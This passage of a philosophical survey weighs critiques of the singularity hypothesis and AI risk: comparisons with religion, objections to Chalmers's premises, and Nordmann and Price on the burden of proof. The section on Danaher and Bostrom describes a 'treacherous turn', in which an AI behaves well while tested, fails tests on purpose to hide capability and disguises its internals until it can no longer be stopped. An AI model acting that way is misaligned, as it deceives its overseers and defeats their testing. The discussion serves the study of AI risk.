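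Explaining why people want something to be true does not show whether it is true. Proudfoot acknowledged in a note that her account does not falsify the singularity hypothesis, any more than it falsifies the claims of supernatural religion.

Proudfoot also questioned whether a person could survive being uploaded. Suppose a company scans a woman's brain and runs two copies, A and B. If A and B are both the woman, then by the ordinary logic of identity A is B. But A may be writing a letter while B plays chess, so they can't be the same person. Making only one copy does not help, because a copy doesn't become the original just because nobody makes a second. Parfit, whose work Proudfoot discussed, thought that identity matters less than people suppose, and that dying in this way is "about as good as ordinary survival".

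The dispute is about whether a human being can live forever in a computer, and Bostrom's paperclip maker example does not depend on the answer. Even if engineers built a superintelligence by scanning someone's brain, it could be dangerous without being the same person as the donor.

### When the origin of a belief counts against it

Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to conclude that a belief is false because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are an unreliable source of chemistry, but later experiments supported the structure, so a student today can accept it regardless of the daydream.

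The origin of a belief matters when it explains the belief better than the believer's reasons do. If a man thinks it is ten past four because he looked at a clock that stopped last week, he may be right. But he would have thought so whatever the time was, so his belief is not evidence of the time. Similarly, a person's belief in the singularity is not evidence for it if they would have held that belief even if the evidence had pointed the other way.

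Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, predicted the singularity for 2045, a date he could just about hope to live to see. A critic may fairly suspect that he would have chosen a date within his lifetime whatever the evidence. If so, his confidence should not persuade anyone else. Critics still need to answer his graphs of computing speed, because readers can check those without considering his motives.

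Most of these comparisons left aside the prediction of danger, for which the test gives a different result. A wish to live forever explains why someone might believe in uploading, but not why anyone would believe that a machine will kill us all. Omohundro's example of a chess robot includes no promise of eternal life, and the ideas behind it came from the economic theory of rational choice rather than from biblical prophecy.

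A critic can say that fear also meets needs, such as the need to feel that one lives at the decisive moment in history and is among the few who understand it. That may well be true of some people, but the critic must still show that this need explains their worry better than the arguments do, which is difficult without first finding a flaw in the arguments.

### Steinhart's digital theology

Eric Steinhart, a philosopher at William Paterson University in New Jersey, accepted the Christian ancestry and went on to examine the ideas anyway. Steinhart (2012), in *Digital Theology*, called it superficial to dismiss them as a Christian heresy. He wrote out the premises behind four hopes of digital immortality and tested each:

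- *Uploading a living person.* Steinhart found it quite plausible that computers will one day have enough power to realize a mind. He was unsure whether the result would be the same person. Philosophers in a 2009 survey split evenly on whether someone survives teleportation, which raises the same problem.
- *Rebuilding the dead from the traces they left.* This is what Kurzweil hopes to do for his father. Steinhart thought the objection to it looked fatal, because the fine structure of the brain decays within minutes of death, and diaries and medical records preserve far too little.
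- *Simulating every possible human being, so that the dead are bound to turn up among them.* Nothing passes from the dead person to the simulated one, who is therefore somebody new and exactly similar. Steinhart also thought that a computer powerful enough to do this was extremely unlikely.
- *Promotion to a higher world.* If our universe is itself a simulation, whoever runs it might copy us into their own. Steinhart considered this very uncertain but intriguing.

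Some of these hopes do much better than others, which a critic who stopped at their shared ancestry would never find out.

In *The Singularity: Beyond Philosophy of Mind*, a reply to Chalmers, Steinhart used the parallels to do theology. He took Good's chain of machines that design better machines and applied it to gods. A minimal god designs a slightly greater one, which designs a greater one still, and since the series has no last member, there is no supreme being of the traditional kind. He also thought uploading had made the resurrection of the body intelligible, as a topic in computer science. He wrote that whether the singularity actually happens in our universe is "not very interesting" metaphysically, though it matters more to someone deciding whether to fund safety research.

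Some believers in the singularity welcome the comparison with religion. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, Cannon (2011), then president of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, responded to a magazine writer who worried that religious language would make people take the singularity less seriously. Lincoln Cannon replied that, for those who feel the weight of religion, nothing is more motivating. He rejected blind faith and recommended a trust that takes account of both our ignorance and our power to shape the future. Calling belief in the singularity a religion is a criticism only to people who already think religious belief is unfounded.

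### Danaher's comparison with skeptical theism

John Danaher, a lecturer in law at the National University of Ireland, Galway, made a much narrower comparison, between one step in Bostrom's reasoning and one step in the defense of God (*Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, 2015). He said that he wanted to "debug" the case for risk, and he had no wish to ridicule anyone.

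Skeptical theism is a reply to the problem of evil. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only where some greater good required it. The philosopher William Rowe imagined a deer suffering unseen in a forest fire. He argued that its agony doesn't seem necessary for any greater good, so it probably isn't, and so God probably does not exist. Skeptical theists reject the step from "doesn't seem" to "probably isn't". They argue that people, unlike an all-knowing God, know only a little about which goods there are and how they depend on one another, so our failure to see a reason for the suffering is poor evidence that there is none.

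Critics say this reply leads to too much doubt. Suppose a woman walking in the woods finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding. If she can't tell whether suffering serves a greater good, she can't tell whether she ought to untie the child. She also can't trust scripture, since God might have reasons for lying that she can't understand.

Bostrom faced a similar objection, that engineers could keep a new AI in a closed environment (a "box"), test it many times in simulated situations, and release it only if it behaved well. He replied that an AI with unfriendly goals, if clever enough to realize that people were testing it, would behave well until it was too strong for them to stop. He called this the treacherous turn. The AI might also fail some tests deliberately to hide how capable it had become. The programmers could inspect its internal workings, but Bostrom thought it might learn to disguise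 those as well. Good behavior in the box would then be weak evidence of good goals. Like the skeptical theists, he rejected an inference from how things seem to how they are by pointing to the gap between our minds and a far greater one.

Danaher thought that this move might have a price too, and that it could fall due in either of two opposite ways.

One response to Bostrom's idea of the treacherous turn is a reductio, an argument that a view leads to absurdity. If an AI can hide its intelligence, perhaps one already has. By that logic, Danaher suggested, IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson or Google's self-driving car might be biding its time. That sounds silly, and people have relied on testing their machines with reasonable success. He compared Bostrom's doubt about testing to David Hume's observation that past sunrises can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, which is correct but which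 everyone sensibly ignores in daily life. On this view, people should keep worrying about AI, but they should drop or revise the idea of the treacherous turn and put more trust in careful testing.

Danaher's other argument is that Bostrom's reasons support an even stronger conclusion than the one Bostrom drew. A superintelligence might be able to do things that seem outlandish to us. On this reasoning, people should shut down all AI research and hope that no existing system has already turned against them. Even years of benefits would not show that a machine was safe, since one with harmful long-term plans could provide them first. Danaher added that suspicion is easier to justify here than in theology. If God made everything, then everything we observe is some evidence of his intentions, but testers see an AI only in a contrived setting.

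Danaher wanted the people in the debate to say how likely a scenario must be before it should affect what anyone does, but he did not choose between the two arguments. In a summary that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published in May 2015, he withdrew one claim after the researcher Kaj Sotala told him that people understood existing AI systems well enough to be confident that none was secretly plotting. Danaher agreed that he had pushed the point too far, but he still doubted that anyone would know what to look for as the systems improved.

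The comparison with Hume is the weakest part of the reductio. Hume's doubt applies equally to every prediction, including predictions about things that have no motive to deceive us, such as the sun. Bostrom distrusted one kind of evidence, a confined machine's good behavior, because the machine might behave well in order to be released. Similarly, an inspector who suspects that a restaurant is clean only for announced visits is not a skeptic about induction. The comparison with God is also looser than Danaher suggests. God's reasons for allowing suffering are supposed to be beyond human understanding, but a machine's reason for behaving well in confinement is easy to understand.

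Some of Bostrom's stranger examples resemble religious belief more closely. He imagined an AI that misbehaves and lets its programmers destroy it because it has calculated that they will build a successor with similar goals. Once both good and bad behavior fit the hypothesis that an AI has a hidden plan, no test could count against that hypothesis.

A little arithmetic shows how much testing can achieve in the ordinary case. Suppose that, before any tests, there is a 50% chance that a machine is safe, a 40% chance that it is dangerous and does nothing to hide it, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous and conceals the fact. Safe machines and concealing ones pass every test. An openly dangerous one passes each test half the time. After ten passes, the probability that the machine is safe is

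0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.83.

The tests have raised the probability that the machine is safe from 50% to 83%, which is far from Humean skepticism. But passing a thousand more tests would leave it at 83%, because they can't distinguish a safe machine from a concealing one. If the initial chance of concealment is only 0.1%, which seems high for Watson, the highest probability that testing can reach rises to 99.8%. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that Danaher's two arguments apply to different machines. Testing is good evidence about a system too simple to deceive anyone, and it becomes weaker evidence as the system gets cleverer. To raise the limit, engineers need evidence that the machine can't fake. The 2026 study that decoded a grid-navigating agent's plans from its internal activity is a small step toward such evidence.

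Danaher's paper addresses the case for risk, whereas Geraci's and Proudfoot's findings don't change the probability of Bostrom's two theses. The treacherous turn is an application of instrumental convergence, since passing the tests would help a machine achieve almost any goal that it can't pursue inside the box. Anyone who accepts the reductio has to explain where that reasoning goes wrong. If testing turns out to be reliable, people could discover a machine's final goals before releasing it, and it would matter much less that those goals might differ from ours. In a note, Danaher expressed some sympathy for the view that a more intelligent being is more likely to discover moral truths and act on them. That view would challenge the orthogonality thesis directly, but he didn't develop it.

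### The comparison in the 2020s

Later writers extended the comparison to the dangers of AI. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, observed that many people were interpreting developments in AI with human extinction in mind. The anthropologist Beth Singler did fieldwork among groups interested in the singularity for *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism* (2019). She described both hope and despair in these groups and traced them to anxiety.

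In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), the best-known critique of the decade, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued instead that the ambition to build a machine with general intelligence has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics. Their acronym stands for seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had objected in 2023, when the acronym was new, that it lumped together movements with conflicting beliefs and treated them as something like a conspiracy.

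If Gebru and Torres are right about the ancestry, people have reason to ask whose interests the builders of AI have in mind, but it does not follow that the machines would be harmless. The same paper also argues that engineers can test a system that has a defined job, but nobody can properly test the safety of one that is meant to do everything. That argument does bear on danger, and it does not depend on the ancestry. It is close to Danaher's *a fortiori* argument, and someone who already fears superintelligence could accept it.

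Comparisons with religion have also continued. In February 2026, the Social Science Research Council published Ruby Thelot's essay *the ai apocalypse*, which compares the fear of superintelligence with Gog and Magog, the enemies whose coming leads to messianic redemption in Jewish thought. The comparison fits the views of people who expect a terrible trial followed by paradise, but it fits Bostrom's paperclip maker poorly because that scenario leaves nobody to redeem. Noema's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* describes the disagreement between people who dread superintelligence and people who are impatient for it as an old religious schism. Since that comparison applies to both sides, it doesn't help in choosing between them.

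An article from Religion News Service notes that prophets of destruction call on their hearers to repent, while those who speculate about an AI apocalypse ask developers to work on the "alignment problem" of giving a machine goals that fit with ours. The article adds that the fear of extinction has done little to make AI's promoters reluctant to build such machines, and has instead convinced them to spend more money and effort on preventing the machines from wiping us out.

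## Objections that superintelligence cannot be built

Comparisons with religion don't show whether people can build a superintelligence, because a belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. Some skeptics argued that people can't build one. If they are right, the first premise of the case for risk is false, whatever Bostrom's two theses imply about how such a machine would behave.

Most of these objections were responses to Chalmers's 2010 paper. In his chapter on faith, Bringsjord called the paper's first premise uncertain. But Chalmers argues for each of his three premises, and a critic who thinks superintelligence is impossible has to say which argument fails.

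### Chalmers's premises and their support

Chalmers's first premise is that people will build a machine at least as intelligent as an average human ("AI") within centuries. His second is that machines more intelligent than any human ("AI+") will follow within decades, and his third is that superintelligent machines ("AI++") will follow within decades of those. He counted a machine as AI++ if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

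Each premise of Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a shortage of energy. Chalmers did not define it as anything that would prevent a singularity, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial.

He gave two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, so people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

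Carl Shulman and Bostrom found a weakness in the evolutionary argument. Even if evolution almost never produces intelligence, anyone able to consider the question must live where it did, so our own existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. The separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses is better evidence. Partly for this reason, Chalmers later gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on the argument that the brain can be simulated.

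The second premise depends on what Chalmers called extendible methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction isn't one, because getting better at it doesn't produce cleverer children. Copying a brain may not be one either, since a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original. But programmers can improve almost any program, and Chalmers expected that they could improve learning methods too.

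The third premise is Good's intelligence explosion. It requires a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers considered this the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising for an opponent to attack.

### The 2012 symposium

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on Chalmers's paper. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers counted about four that wholeheartedly expected a singularity, about eleven that were sympathetic, three that were mildly skeptical and about seven that were wholly skeptical. He did not classify Richard Brown's, which was about consciousness. The journal had invited many of the contributors, so the tally is not a survey of academic opinion. Of the nine contributors Chalmers listed as academic philosophers, only Bringsjord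 was wholly skeptical. The other six in the wholly skeptical group came from AI research, cybernetics, neuroscience, psychiatry and cultural studies.

Of the seven wholehearted skeptics, Chalmers thought only Bringsjord, Drew McDermott (an AI researcher) and Arkady Plotnitsky (a cultural theorist) engaged with his premises in detail. Chalmers was judging his own critics, and Awret, who edited the two issues, was a little more generous. Awret read the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield and the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen as rejecting particular steps of the argument from brain simulation.

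### Bringsjord on what a Turing machine can create

In his symposium paper, Bringsjord goes further than the chapter on faith and argues that one of Chalmers's premises must be false. He sorts systems by what they can compute. Level M2 covers whatever an ordinary Turing machine can do. A system at level M3 can do more than that, and might, for example, always be able to determine whether a given program will eventually stop.

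Bringsjord's main argument was that a system at M2 can never create one at M3. Suppose an ordinary computer wrote a program that could always determine whether other programs stop. The computer could then run that program and get the answers itself, which Turing proved impossible. Bringsjord concluded that a chain of machines that starts with ordinary AI will never reach AI++. He also argued that people are at M3 and AI is stuck at M2, so AI can't even reach the human level.

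The first of Chalmers's two replies to the main argument is that systems with the same computational limits can differ enormously in intelligence. If people are at M2, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that Einstein was near the highest intelligence possible at that level. A superintelligence could therefore be far more intelligent than any human and still be unable to determine, for every program, whether it stops.

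The second reply is that the proof covers only cases where a machine creates something using nothing but its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can imitate, an ordinary computer might control a factory that builds devices using those processes. The computer's instructions would be computable even if the devices did something no Turing machine could.

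Chalmers replied that there is little reason to place people at M3. Bringsjord had elsewhere relied on Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Philosophers such as J. R. Lucas inferred that mathematicians do not follow such rules, because they can see that the unproved statement is true. A common answer is that mathematicians can see this only if they know the rules are consistent, and nobody knows that about the rules, if any, that govern their own thinking. Finally, Chalmers repeated his point from 2010 that engineers might build into a machine whatever natural processes put people at M3.

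The first reply alone defeats the main argument. Bringsjord's theorem is correct, but it concerns a kind of power that a machine wouldn't need to outwit people. His claim about people is a more serious objection to Chalmers, but it depends on a premise that few computer scientists accept.

### McDermott on shrinking improvements

McDermott pointed out that a series of improvements can go on forever without getting very far, if each is exponentially smaller than the one before. Chalmers had mentioned this possibility himself in 2010, with successive gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. If the human designers score 100 on some scale of intelligence, the machines that follow score about

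110, 115.5, 118.4, 119.9, 120.6, …

and none of them ever passes 121.4. If every generation is instead 10% better than the last, the scores are

110, 121, 133.1, 146.4, 161.1, …

and the forty-ninth machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as its human designers, which is the multiple Chalmers offered as an example of superintelligence.

Chalmers replied that his definitions already excluded the first series, because each machine in his chain must exceed its creator by at least a fixed amount. This keeps the argument valid, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will be able to build the next machine. McDermott's series still describes what might happen if the proportionality thesis is false.

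Gains can also shrink without intelligence ever reaching a limit. Suppose successive generations gain 10%, then a half of 10%, a third of 10%, a quarter of 10% and so on. Intelligence then grows without bound, but it takes more than 600 generations to double and about 6 × 10¹⁹ to increase a hundredfold. At a million generations a second, that would take nearly two million years. So a skeptic only has to show that improvements get harder quickly enough, not that intelligence has a ceiling. The believer's case doesn't require improvements to continue forever, since about fifty gains of 10% would increase intelligence a hundredfold.

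McDermott's other objection was that no method is extendible without limit. He cited the conjecture P ≠ NP, which implies that for many puzzles whose answers are easy to check, no fast method will find the answer in every case. He required an extendible method to produce programs that quickly solve every puzzle of this kind up to an ever larger size. If the conjecture is true, as most computer scientists believe, no method can do that. But people can't solve all those puzzles either, and a machine could vastly outperform people without doing so. Chalmers added that he needed extendible methods only for the small step from AI to AI+. After that, he expected cleverer machines to think of new methods.

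Chalmers also thought McDermott had conceded too much. McDermott allowed that there might be hundreds of machines somewhat more intelligent than any human. Chalmers argued that if these machines ran fast enough to do in one second what the Manhattan Project's scientists did in years, the result would be very close to a superintelligence, even if no single machine ever got much cleverer.

### Whether cleverer machines design still cleverer ones

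Chalmers was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis. His own evidence for it was thin. He had suggested that small differences in design ability produce large differences in results, since Turing helped to invent the computer and an average person would have designed nothing important. That is a single comparison, and it isn't clear that Turing's advantage was small.

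A teacher in an audience at Berkeley gave Chalmers a parody that shows the gap in Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. A "superteacher" is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better ones, causing a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers thought the likely reasons were that a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that brains have limited capacity. He said that a defender of Good's argument could claim that designing machines is different, but he did not show that it is.

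The philosopher David Thorstad later made this objection central to his case against the singularity hypothesis. According to a summary of his paper, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on a chip rose about 33-millionfold in fifty years, but computers plainly did not become 33 million times as intelligent.

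This is better evidence than anything in the symposium, but its strength depends on the scale. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent has expected odds of about ten to one, and at 800 points the odds are a hundred to one, so a steady rise in rating multiplies the odds of winning. Chalmers had conceded in 2010 that his argument could succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Neither side can settle the question with a graph until someone says which measure matters.

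A separate difficulty concerns the speed of self-improvement. Suppose computers double their speed after every two years of work, and they do that work themselves. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and infinitely many would fit into four years. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* examines why a real process would stop short of this. Each generation takes some physical time to produce, and growth would probably stop accelerating once nobody could shorten that time. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety.

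The case for risk can rest on that weaker conclusion. Its first premise requires machines that greatly outperform people, and decades of ordinary engineering could produce them without an intelligence explosion.

### Brains, bodies and self-knowledge

Greenfield objected to the idea of simulating a brain because neurons, unlike fixed components, keep adapting to what happens to a person. She also thought that understanding involves more than processing information. Chalmers replied that a simulation could include the adaptation and the chemistry that makes it possible. He also claimed that his argument works just as well if "understanding" replaces "intelligence" throughout.

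Plotnitsky doubted that anyone could simulate something so complex in the time allowed. Chalmers guessed that people would be able to simulate individual cells and their connections by 2100. He allowed a second century for whatever else inside the neurons turned out to matter and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". They show how much depends on the phrase "within centuries", because on his reading much of what the skeptics presented as impossible would only take a long time.

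Heylighen held that intelligence is inseparable from a body and an environment, so a brain in a box would not be very intelligent. Chalmers answered that engineers could give the machine a robot body or simulate its environment too. Heylighen's point seems more useful against the proposal to keep an AI safe by confining it to a virtual world, since on his view confinement would make the AI much less capable.

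The engineer Igor Aleksander argued that people can't design something more intelligent than themselves without complete knowledge of their own minds. Chalmers replied that artificial evolution and machine learning might produce intelligence that their users did not understand. He has turned out to be right about this, at least for a wide range of skills. Developers trained the language models of the 2020s on huge amounts of text without first working out how people think, and they still can't fully explain how the models work. According to Awret, Aleksander also suspected that increases in intelligence bring diminishing returns in design ability, an objection that Thorstad later developed.

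Jesse Prinz, one of the mild skeptics, reasoned that if superintelligent beings are likely to exist, they have probably run many simulations of people, and we are probably in one. He suggested that our creators would destroy us before we could build a superintelligence that threatened them. Chalmers thought they would more likely leave millions of simulations running unobserved, as scientists leave a program running overnight, and would have little to fear from these simulations. Chalmers also counts the destruction of humanity as a defeater, so Prinz's prediction is compatible with the conclusion of Chalmers's argument.

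### Pigliucci on undefined terms and extrapolated curves

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher at the City University of New York, heard Chalmers present an early version of the argument there in 2009 and thought it a disgrace to philosophy. He complained that Chalmers had not defined AI, AI+ or AI++, and that nobody can measure intelligence well enough to tell them apart. He accused Chalmers of extrapolating from the growth of computing power without knowing what causes intelligence. He also objected that saying a claim holds "absent defeaters" just means it is true unless it isn't, and that Chalmers had left others to disprove the premises.

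Some of these criticisms were fair of a short talk, but the 2010 paper answers most of them. It defines the three terms, though only by comparison with people and mice, supports each premise, and limits what counts as a defeater. It also rejects using hardware trends to predict when AI will arrive.

The complaint about measurement is harder to answer, and Chalmers devoted a section to it. He replaced intelligence with any ability, G, whose growth brings at least a proportionate growth in the power to create systems with more of G. Programming might be such an ability. If some other ability that people care about, H, rises when G rises far enough, then an explosion in G will bring an explosion in H. This version of the argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, but it can fail in another way, because machines that became far better at programming might not become much better at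 science or war.

Pigliucci wondered, too, why people could not simply unplug the machines. Omohundro's chess robot had been an answer to that question the year before.

Ray Kurzweil defined the singularity as a period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Pigliucci (2011) pointed out that by this definition there have been several already. Kurzweil's charts of accelerating progress included events such as the first flowering plants, rock art and the transistor. Pigliucci called the selection arbitrary and thought it showed only that there had been progress in the history of the universe. He accepted that one can plot the speed of microprocessors, but doubted that "technological change" as a whole can be measured on any uniform scale. He also quoted Kurzweil's 2005 prediction that computers would disappear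 into clothing and the environment by 2010.

These are good reasons to distrust Kurzweil's curves. Several readers commented that they don't justify rejecting an intelligence explosion, which requires only machines that design better machines. Pigliucci answered that he couldn't see how an explosion could happen without accelerating change. But an explosion would produce acceleration and doesn't need a long accelerating trend beforehand, so it could begin even after a century of very little technological progress.

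Pigliucci ended with what he thought might be a decisive argument, the "Pigliucci paradox". Kurzweil expected intelligence to spread from Earth until it filled the universe. If that can happen here, it should already have happened somewhere else, but it hasn't. The argument assumes that other technological civilizations exist. Pigliucci regarded the apparent absence of aliens as serious evidence that they don't, and if they don't, nobody else has had the chance to start a singularity. The argument also doesn't count against the possibility of a machine that takes over one planet and stays there.

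### Landgrebe and Smith

The claim of outright impossibility has continued into the 2020s. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that no machine can equal human intelligence, for mathematical reasons:

1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system.
2. No one can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets the model operate inside a computer.

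Chalmers's argument from brain simulation would fail if the second step is true, so this objection directly challenges his first premise. It is also more specific than Greenfield's or Plotnitsky's doubts because it identifies the kind of obstacle.

The computer scientist William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied that Landgrebe and Smith had shown only a practical impossibility, given current mathematical techniques, and had not ruled out other kinds of theory. In the published version of his reply, he conceded that many people agree with them that the brain is not a computer. But the aim is to build something that does what the brain does, not necessarily in the same way.

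That second point seems decisive, because the two steps lead to the conclusion only if a machine must contain a model of the brain to match it. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without a model of his nervous system. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that other intellectual tasks differ from chess in this respect, which becomes harder with each task that a machine masters without modelling the brain.

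By 2026, such tasks included research mathematics. In May, according to The Decoder, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. These models run on ordinary digital computers, at Bringsjord's level M2. Their results show that a machine with no power beyond a Turing machine's can make discoveries that had eluded mathematicians for decades, though they don't prove that people are also at M2.

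The results in programming bear more on Chalmers's second and third premises. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Aleksander had thought that machines would not be able to design machines as well as people do in the foreseeable future. People still supervise the work, and Anthropic's estimate relies on ratings by its own models, so it does not measure the proportionality thesis. A defender of Landgrebe and Smith can also point out that proofs and programs are unusually easy to check, unlike much of what people do with their intelligence, such as negotiating a peace or raising a child.

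## The charge that superintelligence is hype and a distraction

Someone can accept that people might one day build a superintelligence and still think it a mistake to discuss the subject now, because doing so exaggerates a remote possibility and draws attention away from harm that technology is already doing. This charge doesn't affect Bostrom's two theses, which are about how a superintelligent machine would behave. If the possibility really is remote, the first two premises of the case for risk are doubtful. But even if all five premises were true, the risk might not deserve much attention if that attention would do more good elsewhere.

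### Nordmann's "if" and "then"

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt Technical University, made the charge most carefully, and did so before Bostrom had named his theses. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) wrote about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. Ethicists were debating whether people should use it to live forever or to connect their minds to machines. Nordmann noticed that they relied on sentences in which an "if" clause introduces a technology that may be possible and a "then" clause presents a consequence that needs attention at once. By the end of such a sentence, the reader has forgotten that the technology was only a supposition.

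Nordmann's clearest example is about aging. If people could stop aging, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. This is true even if the research never succeeds. He thought enthusiasts had shortened it into an accusation that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. The accusation makes sense only if the research will work fairly soon.

Nordmann objected to the credulity in such arguments, and also to the attention they took from other technologies. He called ethical concern a "scarce resource". Time that ethicists spend on machines that read thoughts is unavailable for deep-brain stimulation, which in 2007 could already relieve tremors and severe depression. That treatment raised the disturbing prospect that someone could adjust another person's moods by remote control. He also mentioned smart environments full of radio tags, and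 new materials, since few inventions of the twentieth century had mattered more than plastics.

Nordmann objected to imaginary cases only when people presented them as foresight. Philosophers have learned a lot from Descartes's deceiving demon without believing in it, and he thought people could use stories about immortality in the same way, to find out what they value. His standard also counts against some of the skeptics' arguments. In a note, he quoted the logician Alasdair Urquhart's complaint that thought experiments such as Searle's Chinese room look powerful only while we ignore how much computation they would take.

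One of Nordmann's examples was Bostrom, who had written in 2006 that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was "at least as unwarranted as to make the opposite assumption". Bostrom concluded that it was important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann accused him of moving from "nobody is certain" to "both are equally likely". He compared this to the creationist argument that if biologists can't prove evolution absolutely, creationism is just another unproven theory of equal standing. He added that people can build far fewer things than the laws of nature permit.

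The criticism is partly right, because ignorance doesn't make the odds even and Bostrom's wording can suggest that it does. But his conclusion doesn't depend on even odds. A 5% chance of human-level machines by 2050 would have been enough to make the possibility worth considering, and Nordmann gave no reason to think the chance was lower.

Nordmann's example of a well-run debate was global warming. The public and politicians had first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and had then looked for ways to slow it. He remarked that nobody was calling for an ethics of life in a world under water. Confirming the trend first works well for a danger that grows slowly and visibly, but it works less well if the precautions have to be ready before the first dangerous machine exists, as Bostrom believed.

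He also suggested judging whether an extrapolation is reasonable by checking whether anyone is currently funding research based on it. Superintelligence did poorly on this test in 2007, but by 2026 it passed easily because companies were spending heavily to build machines that would outperform people at most tasks.

### Two bits a minute

Nordmann (2008) applied his argument to the singularity by name in *Singular Simplicity*, published in the June 2008 special issue of *IEEE Spectrum*. He doubted that technology was speeding up at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, airplanes, antibiotics and the atomic bomb, and child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80% in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen mainly computers and the contraceptive pill, along with a moon landing that led to little. This is a fair reply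 to Kurzweil's charts but, like Pigliucci's objection to them, it doesn't count against an intelligence explosion.

His best example was the connection between brains and computers. In 2002, paralyzed patients with implanted electrodes could send a computer 2 bits of information a minute. By 2006 they could send 40 bits, or five letters. The minutes of one workshop suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, the connection might be about as fast as natural speech by 2020. In fact a twentyfold gain every four years would give, by 2020,

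40 × 20^(14/4) ≈ 1.4 million bits a minute,

or about 180,000 letters, more than 200 times as fast as anyone talks. The curve ignores the patient, who had to concentrate hard to produce each letter. To remove that limit, scientists would need to know much more about how thoughts correspond to events in the brain, and two measurements of speed contain no information about when they will.

Nordmann also tried to explain why clever people believed such forecasts. Large projects bring together engineers, physiologists and economists who can't check one another's work. They are strict about wild claims in their own field but have to trust their partners' claims about other fields, and so, he wrote, "modest researchers recruit one another into immodest funding schemes". This is a good reason to discount promises in grant applications. It explains warnings of disaster less well, though later critics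 have argued that such warnings also help to attract investment.

### Who has to prove what

Nordmann thought the burden of proof was on people who give warnings. Anyone who wants the public to act on global warming has to produce evidence for it, and he saw no reason to ask less of people who talk about intelligent machines.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. This puts most of the burden of proof on those who dismiss the risk. He was answering a 2023 editorial in which the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday because AI poses risks today. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather damaged the seals in its booster rockets. Engineers at the company that supplied the seals had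 argued for hours against the launch, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers there put the real risk at about 1 in 100.

As a crude upper limit, Price suggests that a technology that might kill everyone should be no riskier than commercial flight, which has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. To dismiss the danger, a critic would then have to be almost certain that it isn't real. Price doesn't think his rule would forbid everything, because the probabilities that AI researchers give for disaster are "very far from tiny".

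Price's rule depends on a rough probability from people who know the subject. He acknowledges that the *Challenger* engineers had designed the part they were worried about, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence. In 2007, few leading AI researchers were giving warnings, so Nordmann had more excuse for demanding evidence than *Nature* did in 2023. But the rule only identifies dangers we may not ignore. Pandemics and nuclear war also meet its low threshold, and the rule doesn't settle how to divide scarce attention among these dangers.

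### Floridi's three dogmas

Floridi made the charge with jokes. Floridi's *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), which appeared in a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association, attributes three dogmas to the "Church of Singularitarians":

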